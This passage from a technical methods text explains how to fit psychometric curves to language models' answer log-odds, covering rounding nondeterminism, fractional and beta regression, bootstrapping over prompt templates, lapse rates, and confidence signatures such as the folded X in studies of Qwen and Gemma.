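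Matching also lowers accuracy. At 75% correct, it reduces an otherwise ideal observer's efficiency to about 50%, where efficiency is the squared ratio of the observer's d′ to the best possible d′. The loss is smaller in the jar example, where at 20 beans above τ, greedy choice gives A for 75% of items and sampling gives A for 72%.

A sampled model can still be very consistent if it is overconfident. Murray and colleagues point out that an observer that chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities will give the same answers on both passes if those probabilities are all 0 or 1, even when it performs at chance. High agreement between two sampled runs therefore indicates large log-odds, whether or not they are justified.

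### Rounding errors in the logits

The logits can differ slightly between runs because computers round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show two BF16 runs of the same prompt that produced the same text until one word. For that word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The log-odds between the two words differed by about 0.125 nats across the runs, enough to change the greedy choice.

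Laubrock found differences of a similar size when he scored the same items on two types of graphics processor (GPU), the NVIDIA V100 and A100. In half precision, the log-odds differed by at most 0.10 nats per item and correlated above 0.998. Reusing stored intermediate results instead of recomputing them changed the log-odds by at most 0.06 nats in a check of 102 scores. An error of 0.10 nats corresponds to one bean in the jar task, which is negligible next to a σ of 3 nats. It could matter when comparing two prompts that differ by a few tenths of a nat. Laubrock compared his interventions across layers only with control runs on the same hardware.

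Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues point to parallel GPU threads, whose scheduling can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, mainly blames changes in batch size, the number of requests processed together, which on a shared server depends on how busy the server is. According to the post, thread scheduling is not the main cause because a forward pass returns identical results if the server processes exactly the same set of requests.

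The company requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company replaced the operations whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same, which supports its explanation. Yuan and colleagues' experiments do not contradict it, since they compared different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes rather than exact repetitions. A researcher who runs a model locally can therefore make the log-odds repeatable by fixing the hardware, the software and the batches. Users of a commercial API usually cannot control any of these.

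Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on token probabilities in 50 runs per configuration, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of GPU. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied most between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 and 1. Under the logistic function, a small error δ in the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p)δ, so an error of 0.10 nats changes a probability of 0.50 by 0.025 but one of 0.98 by only 0.002. Rounding errors are therefore largest around the PSE on a plot of probabilities, but about equally large everywhere on the log-odds scale. The errors increased with batch size and were similar across models and GPUs. Each model ran on a single GPU, and Fu and colleagues expect more variation when a model is spread over several.

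Rounding error changes a greedy choice only when the two answers are nearly tied. In the example with σ = 3, about 2.7% of the items at x = τ have log-odds within 0.10 nats of zero and could switch answers on different hardware. Switches are more likely in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since one changed word early on can lead to a different argument. Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding to run a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 12 hardware and batch configurations. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. The answer log-odds of such a model depend on the reasoning text as well as the prompt, so they can differ between runs by far more than the rounding error of a single forward pass.

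## Fitting a curve to probabilities instead of counts

A forward pass gives an item's probability with almost no error, but standard programs for fitting psychometric functions expect counts. With n_i trials at stimulus strength x_i and a proportion y_i of "A" responses, they look for the curve ψ that maximises the binomial log-likelihood, which Treutwein and Strasburger build up from single trials:

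Σ n_i [ y_i log ψ(x_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − ψ(x_i)) ]

(A constant that does not depend on the curve is left out.) Levels with more trials get more weight, and the trial counts also determine the standard errors.

A probability read from a model has no trial count, n. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) treats such a probability in one analysis as the share of answers in a sample of test takers, and in another as the response probability of a single imaginary test taker. Neither interpretation supplies a value of n. If a researcher enters the same invented n for all five jar items, the fitted slope is 0.1 nats per bean whatever the value, because n multiplies the whole sum. But the standard error of the slope falls from 0.091 with n = 1 to 0.0091 with n = 100 and 0.0009 with n = 10,000, so the researcher could make any nonzero slope significant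 by choosing a large enough n.

### Fractional logistic regression

Economists met this problem with quantities such as the share of a firm's workers who join its pension plan. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, proposed keeping the binomial formula but dropping the counts. In the notation used here, the method maximises

Σ [ y_i log ψ(x_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − ψ(x_i)) ],

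where y_i is now the model's probability of A for item i. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between the observed and fitted probabilities. If ψ is logistic, the best curve satisfies two equations:

Σ (y_i − ψ(x_i)) = 0 and Σ x_i (y_i − ψ(x_i)) = 0

Each item therefore pulls on the curve in proportion to the difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1.

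The method assumes only that the mean probability at each stimulus strength follows the chosen curve. Papke and Wooldridge show that the estimates are then consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of independent items grows, however the individual probabilities scatter around the mean. Their standard errors come from that scatter. Writing v_i for the vector (1, x_i), the estimated covariance matrix of the intercept and slope is

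A⁻¹BA⁻¹, with A = Σ ψ_i(1 − ψ_i) v_i v_iᵀ and B = Σ (y_i − ψ_i)² v_i v_iᵀ.

An invented n would cancel out, because it would multiply A by n and B by n². Software may not handle fractions correctly. Papke and Wooldridge found that Stata at the time turned them into zeros and ones before fitting a logit. In R, the quasibinomial family accepts fractions.

### Least squares on the log-odds

The other obvious method is to fit a straight line to the answer log-odds L_i by minimising

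Σ [ L_i − β(x_i − α) ]².

This resembles the oldest way of fitting psychometric functions. According to Treutwein and Strasburger, Fechner proposed a linear regression on transformed proportions, and Müller in 1879 and Urban in 1908 added weights inversely proportional to the expected error. Counts need these weights because, after 50 trials, the log-odds of a proportion have a standard error of about 0.28 nats if the true probability is 0.5, but about 1.0 if it is 0.98. A model's log-odds have no counting error, and their rounding error is about the same size across the scale, so the original reason for giving extreme values less weight no longer applies.

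Unweighted least squares assumes that the items' deviations from the line average zero and are equally spread at every stimulus strength. If both assumptions hold, it estimates the slope for a single item. Papke and Wooldridge wanted the mean of y, and they object that a regression on the log-odds cannot recover it without further assumptions about the deviations. They also object that the log-odds are infinite when y is exactly 0 or 1, and about 40% of their pension plans had full participation. For a language model, a researcher may want either the slope for a single item or the slope of the mean across items. The two differ whenever items differ, as the comparison of single-item and pooled curves showed.

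### One saturated item

The five jar items lie exactly on a logistic curve, so both methods give a slope of 0.1 and a PSE of +4 beans. Adding an item with 140 beans in jar A gives a point at x = +40, where the old curve predicts log-odds of 3.6 and a probability of 0.973. If the model gives a probability of 0.9999 instead, the log-odds are 9.21.

| Fit to all six items | Slope (nats per bean) | PSE (beans) |
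|---|---|---|
| Fractional logistic regression | 0.107 | +3.7 |
| Least squares on the log-odds | 0.180 | 0.0 |
| Least squares, probabilities capped at 0.999 | 0.147 | +1.1 |
| Least squares, probabilities capped at 0.99 | 0.114 | +2.9 |

The new item raises the least-squares slope by 80% and moves the PSE by four beans, even though it is the item furthest from the PSE. The fractional fit barely changes because 0.9999 and 0.973 differ by only 0.027. Capping the probabilities before taking log-odds is a common remedy, but here the slope depends largely on the cap. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) adds a small constant to the probabilities before its logit transform, which has a similar effect, so any such analysis should report the constant's value.

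The fractional fit's stability is also a drawback. The odds at 0.9999 are 273 times those at 0.973, but the difference barely affects the fit. That difference matters if the question is how fast evidence accumulates in the model's answer, and the least-squares residuals (about +2 nats at 140 beans and −2 at 120) correctly show that a straight line is wrong. Some extreme items still affect the fractional fit substantially. If the 120-bean item had a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.832, and there were no sixth item, the fractional slope would rise to 0.130 and the least-squares slope to 0.252.

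Some saturated values result only from rounding. A program that stores 0.99999999 in single precision may return exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite. Subtracting the two log-probabilities avoids this when both are available, since single precision can represent a log-probability of −18 for B. Fractional regression is the safer default for estimating a PSE. Least squares is appropriate for estimating the slopes of individual items over the range where the log-odds look linear. A large disagreement between the two methods is a reason to plot the items before reporting either estimate.

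### Beta regression and overdispersion

Beta regression describes the scatter of the probabilities explicitly. It assumes that the probabilities at strength x follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean ψ(x) and variance

ψ(x)(1 − ψ(x)) / (1 + φ).

A large φ means the items are alike. An item's pull on the curve is proportional to ψ(1 − ψ) times the difference between its log-odds and their expected value. Near-certain items therefore count for less than in least squares, but their pull has no upper limit, unlike in fractional regression. Papke and Wooldridge point out that the estimated mean can be wrong if the scatter does not follow a beta distribution, and that the beta distribution gives exact zeros and ones no probability. *Analyzing Proportions* (Williams, 2019) also covers zero-one inflated beta models, which handle the end points separately.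 That makes sense for pension plans with full participation, but a language model's exact 1 is usually a value like 0.9999 that has been rounded, so a separate process for it would be artificial.

Beta regression is closely related to a method for people. Human data often scatter more than the binomial formula allows, which is called overdispersion, because attention and other conditions drift. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, let the success probability vary from block to block, following a beta distribution with variance η²ψ(1 − ψ). The proportion correct in a block of N trials then has variance

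[ η² + (1 − η²)/N ] ψ(1 − ψ),

which is 1 + (N − 1)η² times the binomial value. As N grows, the second term vanishes and η²ψ(1 − ψ) remains. Probabilities read directly from a model correspond to this limit, with items in the role of blocks and η² = 1/(1 + φ).

The formula also shows how much pooled counts can understate standard errors. In the earlier example with large differences between items (σ = 3 nats), those differences contributed 0.135 of the total variance of 0.25 at the PSE, so η² is 0.54. Schütt and colleagues' example of a strongly overdispersed observer has η² = 0.25 (η = 0.5). With these items, a researcher who sampled 100 answers to each and treated them as independent trials would get standard errors about 7 times too small near the PSE.

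### Items that share a wording

The methods so far treat items as independent, but researchers usually build prompts from templates. One template might ask about beans in jars and another about coins in boxes, each with the same five pairs of numbers. A mixed model gives each template i its own shift u_i:

L_ij = β(x_j − α) + u_i + e_ij

Here j indexes the stimulus strengths, and u_i and e_ij are normally distributed with separate variances. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* uses a regression of this type to compare a model's log-odds with how often people complete a sentence with a given word. Its regression includes a random shift for each sentence stem and each response, which absorbs differences that the repeated stems and words would otherwise add to the residuals.

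Like ordinary least squares, a mixed model of the log-odds gives near-certain items full weight. It can separate u_i from e_ij only if the templates appear at several strengths. Another term can let the slope differ between templates, which is worth checking when some wordings make the numbers harder to find. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function* describes hierarchical fits for several people at once, and templates could take the place of people. But its input includes the number of trials, which a user with token probabilities would again have to invent.

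Using the same templates at every strength makes small jumps between levels much easier to detect, because the shift each template adds cancels when two levels are compared. With σ = 3 and 20 unrelated items at each strength, the difference between two neighbouring level means has a standard error of about 0.95 nats, which is too large to reveal the 0.6-nat jump that a third digit caused in the tokenization example.

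### Resampling items

The simplest way to get a standard error for any of these fits is to bootstrap over items. The program draws as many items as there are in the experiment, with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting PSEs gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Sampling more tokens from the same prompts cannot replace this, because it doesn't show how the model would respond to other prompts.

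If items come in groups, a bootstrap has to resample whole groups. Suppose 100 prompts consist of 20 templates at five strengths each, and all the variation is between templates, with σ = 3 nats. Resampling the 100 prompts separately gives the PSE a standard error of about 3 beans, but the correct value, which resampling the 20 templates gives, is about 6.7 beans. Separate resampling also gives the slope a standard error of about 0.021 nats per bean, which is too large. The correct value is zero, because the template shifts do not affect the slope in this balanced design.

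Groups can overlap. Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two cities had the larger population and formed 50,000 pairs from 5,000 cities, so each city appeared in 20 pairs on average. If a model greatly overestimates one city's population, the error affects every pair containing that city. One solution is to resample the cities and weight each pair by the product of the numbers of times its two cities were drawn. Dong and colleagues' 840 questions form complete sets of four, each combining two tools with two states of the same object, such as a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. All four questions depend on knowing what the two tools do, so a bootstrap should at least keep each set together.

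Any bootstrap is unreliable when there are few groups, and five templates are unlikely to represent the variety of possible wordings. Schütt and colleagues cite several studies in which bootstrap intervals for psychometric functions were too narrow.

### Floors, ceilings and lapses

A curve that runs from 0 to 1 can fit badly if the real responses level off earlier. Wichmann and Hill (2000) demonstrate this in *The psychometric function I* with six blocks of a detection task, five with 50 trials and the last with 49. The observer makes no mistakes at the strongest stimulus until the fiftieth trial, when a blink causes a wrong guess. If the lapse rate is fixed at zero, this single error reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A free lapse rate brings it back to 1.062. The error has a large effect because the curve predicted almost perfect performance at that level, and the logarithm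 of a tiny predicted error rate is a large negative number, so the fit can only make the error less improbable by becoming shallower.

In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, with true lapse rates of up to 0.05, fixing the lapse rate at zero lowered the estimated slope by up to 30%. More trials did not reduce the bias. Fixing the rate at another small value worked only when the true rate was within about 0.01 of it. They therefore recommend estimating the lapse rate but restricting it to between 0 and 0.06. They add that this estimate is itself inaccurate because lapses are rare, and that its purpose is to keep lapses from biasing the threshold and slope.

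Using token probabilities does not remove this bias. Suppose a model chooses by option order in 10% of the templates and has a slope of 0.1 nats per bean in the rest. If half of the prompts use each order, the mean probability of A runs from 0.05 to 0.95. At 0, 20 and 40 beans above the PSE, it is 0.50, 0.84 and 0.93. A fractional fit with no floor or ceiling gives a slope of 0.073 for these values and their mirror images below the PSE, and least squares on the log-odds of the mean probabilities gives 0.070. Both are about 30% below the slope of 0.1 in the templates where the model compares the jars.

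The word "lapse" is misleading here, because a model that receives each prompt afresh has no moments of inattention. An upper limit below 1 can have several causes:

- The model may give the wrong answer to certain items at every stimulus strength. A mean of 0.95 could consist of 95% of items near 1 and 5% near 0. Unlike a person's lapses, these errors occur in the same items on every run, so the researcher can read the prompts and look for the cause.
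- Every item may level off at about 0.95. The log-odds then stop rising at about 2.9 nats, which means that further increases in the stimulus no longer affect the answer.
- The researcher may have fitted the raw probability of A without dividing by the answer mass.
- The strongest stimulus may be too weak to show where the curve ends. Wichmann and Hill warn that a fit can then return a large lapse rate even for an observer who performs well.

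The first two cases look identical in a plot of means, but a histogram of the individual probabilities at the strongest level distinguishes them. Adding a floor γ and a ceiling 1 − λ to ψ improves the fit to the mean in both cases, though the first may be better described by two groups of items, each with its own curve.

The 0.06 cap on the lapse rate needs rethinking for models. Wichmann and Hill chose it for motivated human observers, and remark that someone with a higher rate needs encouragement or replacement. A model's upper limit might be 0.7. Measuring that limit takes only a few forward passes, one for each pair of very unequal jars, such as 300 beans in A against 100 in the other. A similar set with A much smaller measures the lower limit.

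Without such items, a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. The Palamedes Toolbox documentation shows an example in which three curves with different locations, slopes and lapse rates fit the data about equally well. When fitting several conditions together, the toolbox by default uses one lapse rate for all of them, on the grounds that lapses do not depend on the stimulus. This is reasonable for lapses caused by a person's blinks, but less safe when comparing two prompts or two models, because the errors may occur on different items in each condition.

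### Other shapes

The logistic function is symmetric around its midpoint, but the model's responses may not be. Sometimes the asymmetry comes from the scale used for the stimulus. If a model compares two numbers by their ratio, the relevant quantity is log(A/B), which is −0.223 for 80 beans against 100 and +0.182 for 120 against 100. Adding 20 beans then changes the evidence by a different amount than removing 20, so a logistic curve fitted against the difference in beans will not quite fit. Kumaran and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio as stimulus strength for both circle sizes and city populations.

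Different families of curves also define the threshold differently. In the Palamedes Toolbox documentation, fits to the five-contrast detection data mentioned earlier give a threshold of 0.059 with the Weibull function and 0.040 with the Quick function, although the two fitted curves are identical. The Weibull threshold is the contrast at which F reaches 0.632, and the Quick threshold is the contrast at which it reaches 0.5. Reporting the stimulus at which ψ reaches a stated probability helps avoid this confusion.

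*Model-free estimation of a psychometric function*, by Żychaluk and Foster, describes an alternative that assumes only that the curve is smooth. To estimate the curve at a strength x₀, the method fits a straight line on a transformed scale such as the log-odds, weighting points near x₀ more heavily, and converts the line's value at x₀ back to a probability. Repeating this at other strengths traces the whole curve, and the PSE is the strength at which the curve crosses one half. The width of the weighting window controls how smooth the curve is. Schütt and colleagues recommend such a fit for the rare human datasets whose curve plateaus partway up.

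With five levels, a local fit does little more than join the points. But finer spacing is easy with a model, and a researcher could test every number of beans from 80 to 120. If the local fit and the logistic curve then give nearly the same PSE, the choice of function hardly matters. If they differ by several beans, the threshold depends on an assumption about shape, and the local fit is better to show.

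### Checks before reporting a threshold

Fitting software will return a PSE for almost any data, so the first step is to check whether the observed probabilities are below one half at some strengths and above it at others. Dong and colleagues call a crossing point estimable if the slope is at least 0.15 per unit of their evidence score and the crossing point's standard error is at most 2.0. Of the 39 models they ran without reasoning, 27 met these conditions. They treat a crossing point outside the tested range of −3 to +3 as a bound, which left 21 models. For 9 of these 21, the rate of Yes answers never reached one half at any score, so only the fitted curve crossed it. They therefore use only the sign and rank order of the crossing points. A stricter rule would be to report a numerical PSE only if the data cross one half, and otherwise to state that it lies above or below the tested range.

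The next check compares the logistic curve with a step function, which has one constant probability below some stimulus value and another above it. A logistic fit to step-shaped data can look acceptable, as it did for Dong and colleagues' models, but its slope then depends mostly on the sizes of the two plateaus and the spacing of the stimuli. In the five-item jar task, the best step lies between 100 and 110 beans, with probabilities of 0.23 and 0.74. It fits worse than the logistic curve, with a cross-entropy 0.039 nats per item higher, even though it has one more parameter. A flat line is also worth including in the comparison, in case the model's probabilities don't depend on the numbers at all.

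These comparisons need held-out items, since a more flexible curve always fits its own data at least as well as a simpler version of itself. The researcher sets aside one-fifth of the templates, fits each candidate curve to the rest, calculates the cross-entropy for the templates set aside, and repeats this until every template has been left out once. Setting aside single prompts would make the test too easy, because the same template at a neighbouring strength would still be in the fitting data. AIC and similar criteria, which add a fixed penalty for each extra parameter, are not a substitute if the likelihood contains invented trials. With 100 items, an improvement of 0.0001 nats per item raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 at n = 1 and by 100 at n = 10,000, so the choice of n could determine which curve is selected.

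Standard goodness-of-fit tests have the same problem. For human data, Schütt and colleagues recommend the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model with a free probability for every block and the fitted curve. Its expected value is about 1 per block if the blocks are large and the binomial model is correct. Token probabilities have no such reference value. Papke and Wooldridge instead test whether extra terms, such as the square of x, improve the fit by more than the scatter of the data would explain, using a version of the test that makes no assumption about the variance. When there are several independent items at each stimulus strength, the researcher can also compare the distance between the mean at each strength and the curve with the scatter among items at that strength. This kind of test may miss a small misfit if the items vary widely, so it is still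 useful to plot the mean residual at each strength when the curve passes.

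## Tests of whether the answer log-odds behave as a decision variable

A curve can fit well even if a model's answer log-odds are only a heuristic score and don't behave like an observer's decision variable. To test whether they do, Kumaran and colleagues used a method that neuroscientists had developed for rats and people.

### Statistical decision confidence

The method starts from the signal detection model with its threshold at zero. A stimulus of signed strength Δ, positive when A is the correct answer, produces the measurement d = Δ + ε, where ε is noise. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that the resulting choice is correct, given the measurement:

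confidence = P(choice correct | d)

The sign of d determines the choice, and confidence grows with |d| because a measurement farther from zero is less likely to have the wrong sign. For the answer log-odds L to stand in for d, L must be an increasing function of d that changes sign at the same point. L would then contain the information needed to calculate the probability of being correct, even if the model never calculates it.

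Nobody can observe d directly in a rat, a person or a language model, but it should leave recognisable patterns in behaviour. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to categorise odours and combined behavioural data and neural recordings with a computational model. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, later proved several of the patterns without assuming a particular noise distribution. Kumaran and colleagues tested language models for four signatures:

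- The probability of choosing A rises with the strength of the stimulus in favour of A, which is the ordinary psychometric function.
- The signed log-odds rise with it as well.
- Among items of equal strength, answers with larger absolute log-odds are more often correct.
- As the stimulus gets stronger, the absolute log-odds rise on correct trials and fall on errors. The two lines start together and spread apart, a pattern known as the folded X.

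Any score that orders the stimuli correctly can satisfy the first two. The other two are more demanding because they concern variation between items of the same strength.

People can show the same patterns in their confidence ratings. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, asked five people which ear was receiving the faster stream of clicks and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. Over 22,427 trials, as the difference in click rate grew, the ratings rose on correct trials and fell on errors. When the rates were equal, the average rating was around 3, even though the answers were no better than guesses. Hangya and colleagues prove that confidence should average exactly 0.75 in this case if the noise is symmetric and the stimulus strengths are uniformly distributed. Confidence stays this high because the noise often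 pushes d well away from zero and the observer cannot tell that the stimulus was neutral.

### Why confidence falls on errors

The folded X follows from comparing a noisy variable with a threshold. Take the jar task with the same differences between items as before (σ = 3 nats) but a PSE of zero, so that L = 0.1x + ε. If A holds more beans, an error occurs when ε is below −0.1x. With m = 0.1x, and φ for the standard normal density, the averages are

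mean |L| on correct trials = σφ(m/σ) / Φ(m/σ) + m

mean |L| on errors = σφ(m/σ) / (1 − Φ(m/σ)) − m

| Extra beans in jar A | Share of errors | Mean \|L\| when correct (nats) | Mean \|L\| on errors (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| 15 | 31% | 3.03 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 16% | 3.86 | 1.58 |
| 60 | 2% | 6.17 | 1.12 |

(With equal jars there is no correct answer, so the first row splits the answers in half.) With 60 extra beans, the average item has log-odds of +6, so an error requires log-odds more than 6 below the average, which is two standard deviations. Deviations that large are rare, and most of them are only slightly larger than 6, so most wrong answers have log-odds just below zero.

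The same model also explains why larger log-odds predict correct answers at a fixed strength. Dividing the probability density of ε on the correct side by that on the wrong side gives

odds of being correct = exp(2m|L| / σ²)

With 30 extra beans, 66% of answers with an |L| of 1 nat are correct, compared with 97% of those with an |L| of 5 nats.

Hangya and colleagues' proof of the folded X needs two assumptions. First, as the stimulus gets stronger, measurements that give low confidence must become relatively more common among errors, as they do in the table. Second, the rule that converts a measurement into confidence must be the same at every stimulus strength. This assumption fails if the observer can tell how difficult each trial is, a problem that comes up again with blurred images.

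### Many images at each strength

To obtain the variation ε from a deterministic model, Kumaran and colleagues varied details of the images that should not affect the answer. They used three tasks:

- In the contrast task, two patches of visual noise appeared side by side and the model reported which had the higher contrast. The difference in contrast ranged from about −0.40 to +0.40 around a baseline of 0.28, and every image contained newly generated noise. The model answered with the letters M and V, which swapped meanings on half of the trials.
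- In the size task, the model reported which of two circles, one above the other, was larger. Each circle moved at random by up to 6 pixels in each direction.
- In the shape task, the model called a rounded square ANGULAR or ROUND. Its size and position varied, and Kumaran and colleagues measured stimulus strength from the point at which the model itself switched between the two words.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures in all three tasks. For the contrast task, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial scores higher than a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 means no separation between the two. Stimulus strength alone gave an AUROC of 0.864, the absolute log-odds alone gave 0.907, and both together gave 0.926.

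This comparison does not hold strength fixed, so Kumaran and colleagues also grouped the trials into four ranges of strength and fitted a logistic regression of correctness on |L| with a separate intercept for each range. The coefficient of |L| was 4.12 for contrast, 1.46 for size and 1.97 for shape, and all three were far larger than their standard errors.

The folded X also appeared. In the contrast task, |L| rose by 8.08 per unit of contrast difference on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors, which is a rise of about 3.2 nats and a fall of about 0.4 over the tested range. In the size task, the slopes were +7.21 on correct trials and −3.70 on errors. A shallow error line is not a problem in itself, since the jar calculation also gives a much shallower line for errors than for correct answers.

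Kumaran and colleagues repeated the tests with three other models. Gemma 3 12B met all the criteria except in the contrast task, where |L| stayed flat on errors instead of falling. |L| still predicted correctness at a fixed strength, and they count the flat line as evidence neither for nor against their interpretation. Gemma 4 12B showed the full pattern for contrast and shape, but they excluded the size task because only 50.9% of its answers were correct. They gave Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, only the contrast task and read its log-odds before it had finished reasoning. It showed the folded X.

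The log-odds did not always predict correctness better than stimulus strength did. In Gemma 4's shape task, their AUROC was 0.815, against 0.908 for stimulus strength. This does not contradict the theory, because if the items at each strength differ little, strength explains most of the errors and |L| can add little.

### Comparing cities from memory

In the three visual tasks, the researcher controls the evidence. When a model compares the populations of two cities, it has to rely on what it learned in training, which the true populations only roughly indicate. In this task, one unit of stimulus strength is a doubling of the population ratio.

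Qwen answered only 61.8% of the 50,000 questions correctly, and its psychometric curve had a shallow slope of 0.90 nats per doubling. The PSE was −0.79, so Qwen chose A and B equally often when city A had about 58% of city B's population. Strength explained little of the variation in the choices (pseudo-R² of 0.069, compared with 0.714 for contrast).

The signatures that depend on variation between items were still present. Among items of similar strength, each additional unit of |L| multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.36. Per doubling, |L| rose by 0.30 on correct trials and fell by 0.15 on errors. In Gemma 3, it rose by 0.68 and fell by 0.59. Sanders and colleagues had found this folded X pattern when 27 people did a similar task, comparing the populations of countries.

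The log-odds may therefore reflect a decision variable even when the curve is shallow. They may follow the evidence that the model retrieves, which may differ greatly from the true ratio. However, |L| predicted correctness only modestly in the city task. Its AUROC was 0.59 in both models, so a correct answer had larger absolute log-odds than an error in 59% of random pairings.

### Withholding uncertain answers

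Kumaran and colleagues next tested whether the log-odds also predict what a model does with its answer. They showed Qwen the contrast image again with its earlier answer and let it either submit the answer or abstain. They instructed it to abstain if its confidence in the answer was below 60%.

Without the option to abstain, 92.2% of Qwen's answers were correct. With it, Qwen submitted only 12.3% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were correct. |L| predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for stimulus strength, and combining the two raised it only to 0.843.

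Qwen's decisions matched a rule of abstaining on the trials with the lowest |L| in 91.6% of cases. An unrelated rule that abstained equally often would have matched in about 78%, because both would abstain on most trials. Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal, which is fair if one considers only which answers Qwen kept. Qwen did not follow the 60% instruction, since 91.2% of the answers it withheld were correct. The log-odds therefore predicted the order in which Qwen would withhold answers, but its threshold for abstaining did not match the probability stated in the prompt.

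### Related confidence signals

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested whether a confidence signal close to the log-odds fits the normal distributions of signal detection theory in four open models. If it does, the shares of correct and wrong answers above a moving cut-off should form a straight line when z-transformed and plotted against each other. A straight line fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.98, so normal distributions described the signal well. However, the distributions for correct and wrong answers often differed in width. The slope of the line, which would be 1 if the widths were equal, was 0.81 in Mistral, 0.86 in the post-trained Llama 3 and 1.18 in its base version.

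A folded X in the log-odds does not imply one in the confidence that a model states in words, which is a different signal. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and asked for a confidence rating after each answer. They calculated meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. For every model in every task, meta-d′ was lower than the actual d′ but more than half of it, so the ratings reflected some, but not all, of the information behind the answers.

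### Blurred scenes

Kumaran and colleagues no longer found the folded X when they switched to CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. They blurred the images to different degrees and asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a certain kind of object was present.

|L| still carried information about correctness. Adding it to the degree of blur raised the AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072. It also improved the predictions after Kumaran and colleagues took account of features such as the number of objects and how crowded they were. On correct trials |L| rose as the images became sharper. On errors it hardly changed, with slopes from −0.09 to +0.14 per standard deviation of sharpness, while those on correct trials ranged from +0.35 to +1.22.

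Even so, the log-odds may still have been behaving as a decision variable. A difference in contrast favours one of the two answers, whereas blur removes information without favouring either. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that predicting the pattern in |L| requires a model of how blur affects the evidence, and that the CLEVR results neither confirm nor refute their interpretation.

*The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019) gives one reason why an ideal observer might not show the folded X here. In its example, a driver in heavy rain cannot see whether a traffic light is red or green, but can see that it is raining. An observer who perceives the difficulty directly should take it into account, and confidence can then rise as stimuli get easier, even on errors.

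In the jar calculation, an observer who knew that the jars differed by x beans, but not which held more, would have log-odds of being correct equal to 2m|L|/σ². On errors, these log-odds average 0.64 nats when the jars differ by 15 beans, 1.05 at 30 and 1.49 at 60. They rise even though |L| falls, because the observer knows the size of the difference and a given |L| is more reliable when the difference is larger.

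Human data fit this explanation reasonably well. Rausch and Zehetleitner found that confidence on errors rose in experiments where difficulty depended on a separate feature of the stimulus, such as how long it was visible, and fell in experiments that varied the balance of evidence between the two answers. Blur is a separate feature, and a model that processes images could presumably detect it. A flat line on errors could come from an observer with partial knowledge of the difficulty or from a poor score, and the CLEVR data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

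### A preference score that passes the tests

The folded X is not sufficient evidence either. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* compared seven rules for deriving confidence from a neural network's output, including the output's entropy and the difference between its two highest scores. All seven produced the folded X, with confidence higher on easy trials than on hard ones when the answer was correct and lower on easy trials than on hard ones when it was wrong.

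Critics suggest that the log-odds could instead be a heuristic preference score, which predicts correctness without being a clean measure of the evidence. Kumaran and colleagues argue that such scores would not generally produce the last two signatures, but simple examples show that some do.

The earlier model that favours the first-listed jar by 3 nats passes these tests because of that bias, which has nothing to do with uncertainty about the beans. When jar A has x extra beans, the model's log-odds L for A are 0.1x + 3 if A is listed first and 0.1x − 3 if it is listed second. With 10 extra beans, the model answers correctly with an |L| of 4 in the first order and wrongly with an |L| of 2 in the second. With 20 extra beans, the values are 5 and 1. Up to 30 extra beans, |L| rises on correct trials and falls on errors, and larger values predict correct answers at every strength.

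A constant bias has a similar effect without any variation between items. If L = 0.1(x − 20), all the errors occur when A has between 0 and 20 extra beans, and |L| shrinks from 2 to 0 over that range. When B has more beans, the answers are correct and |L| grows with the difference. A shifted PSE, like Qwen's in the size task, can therefore contribute to a folded X.

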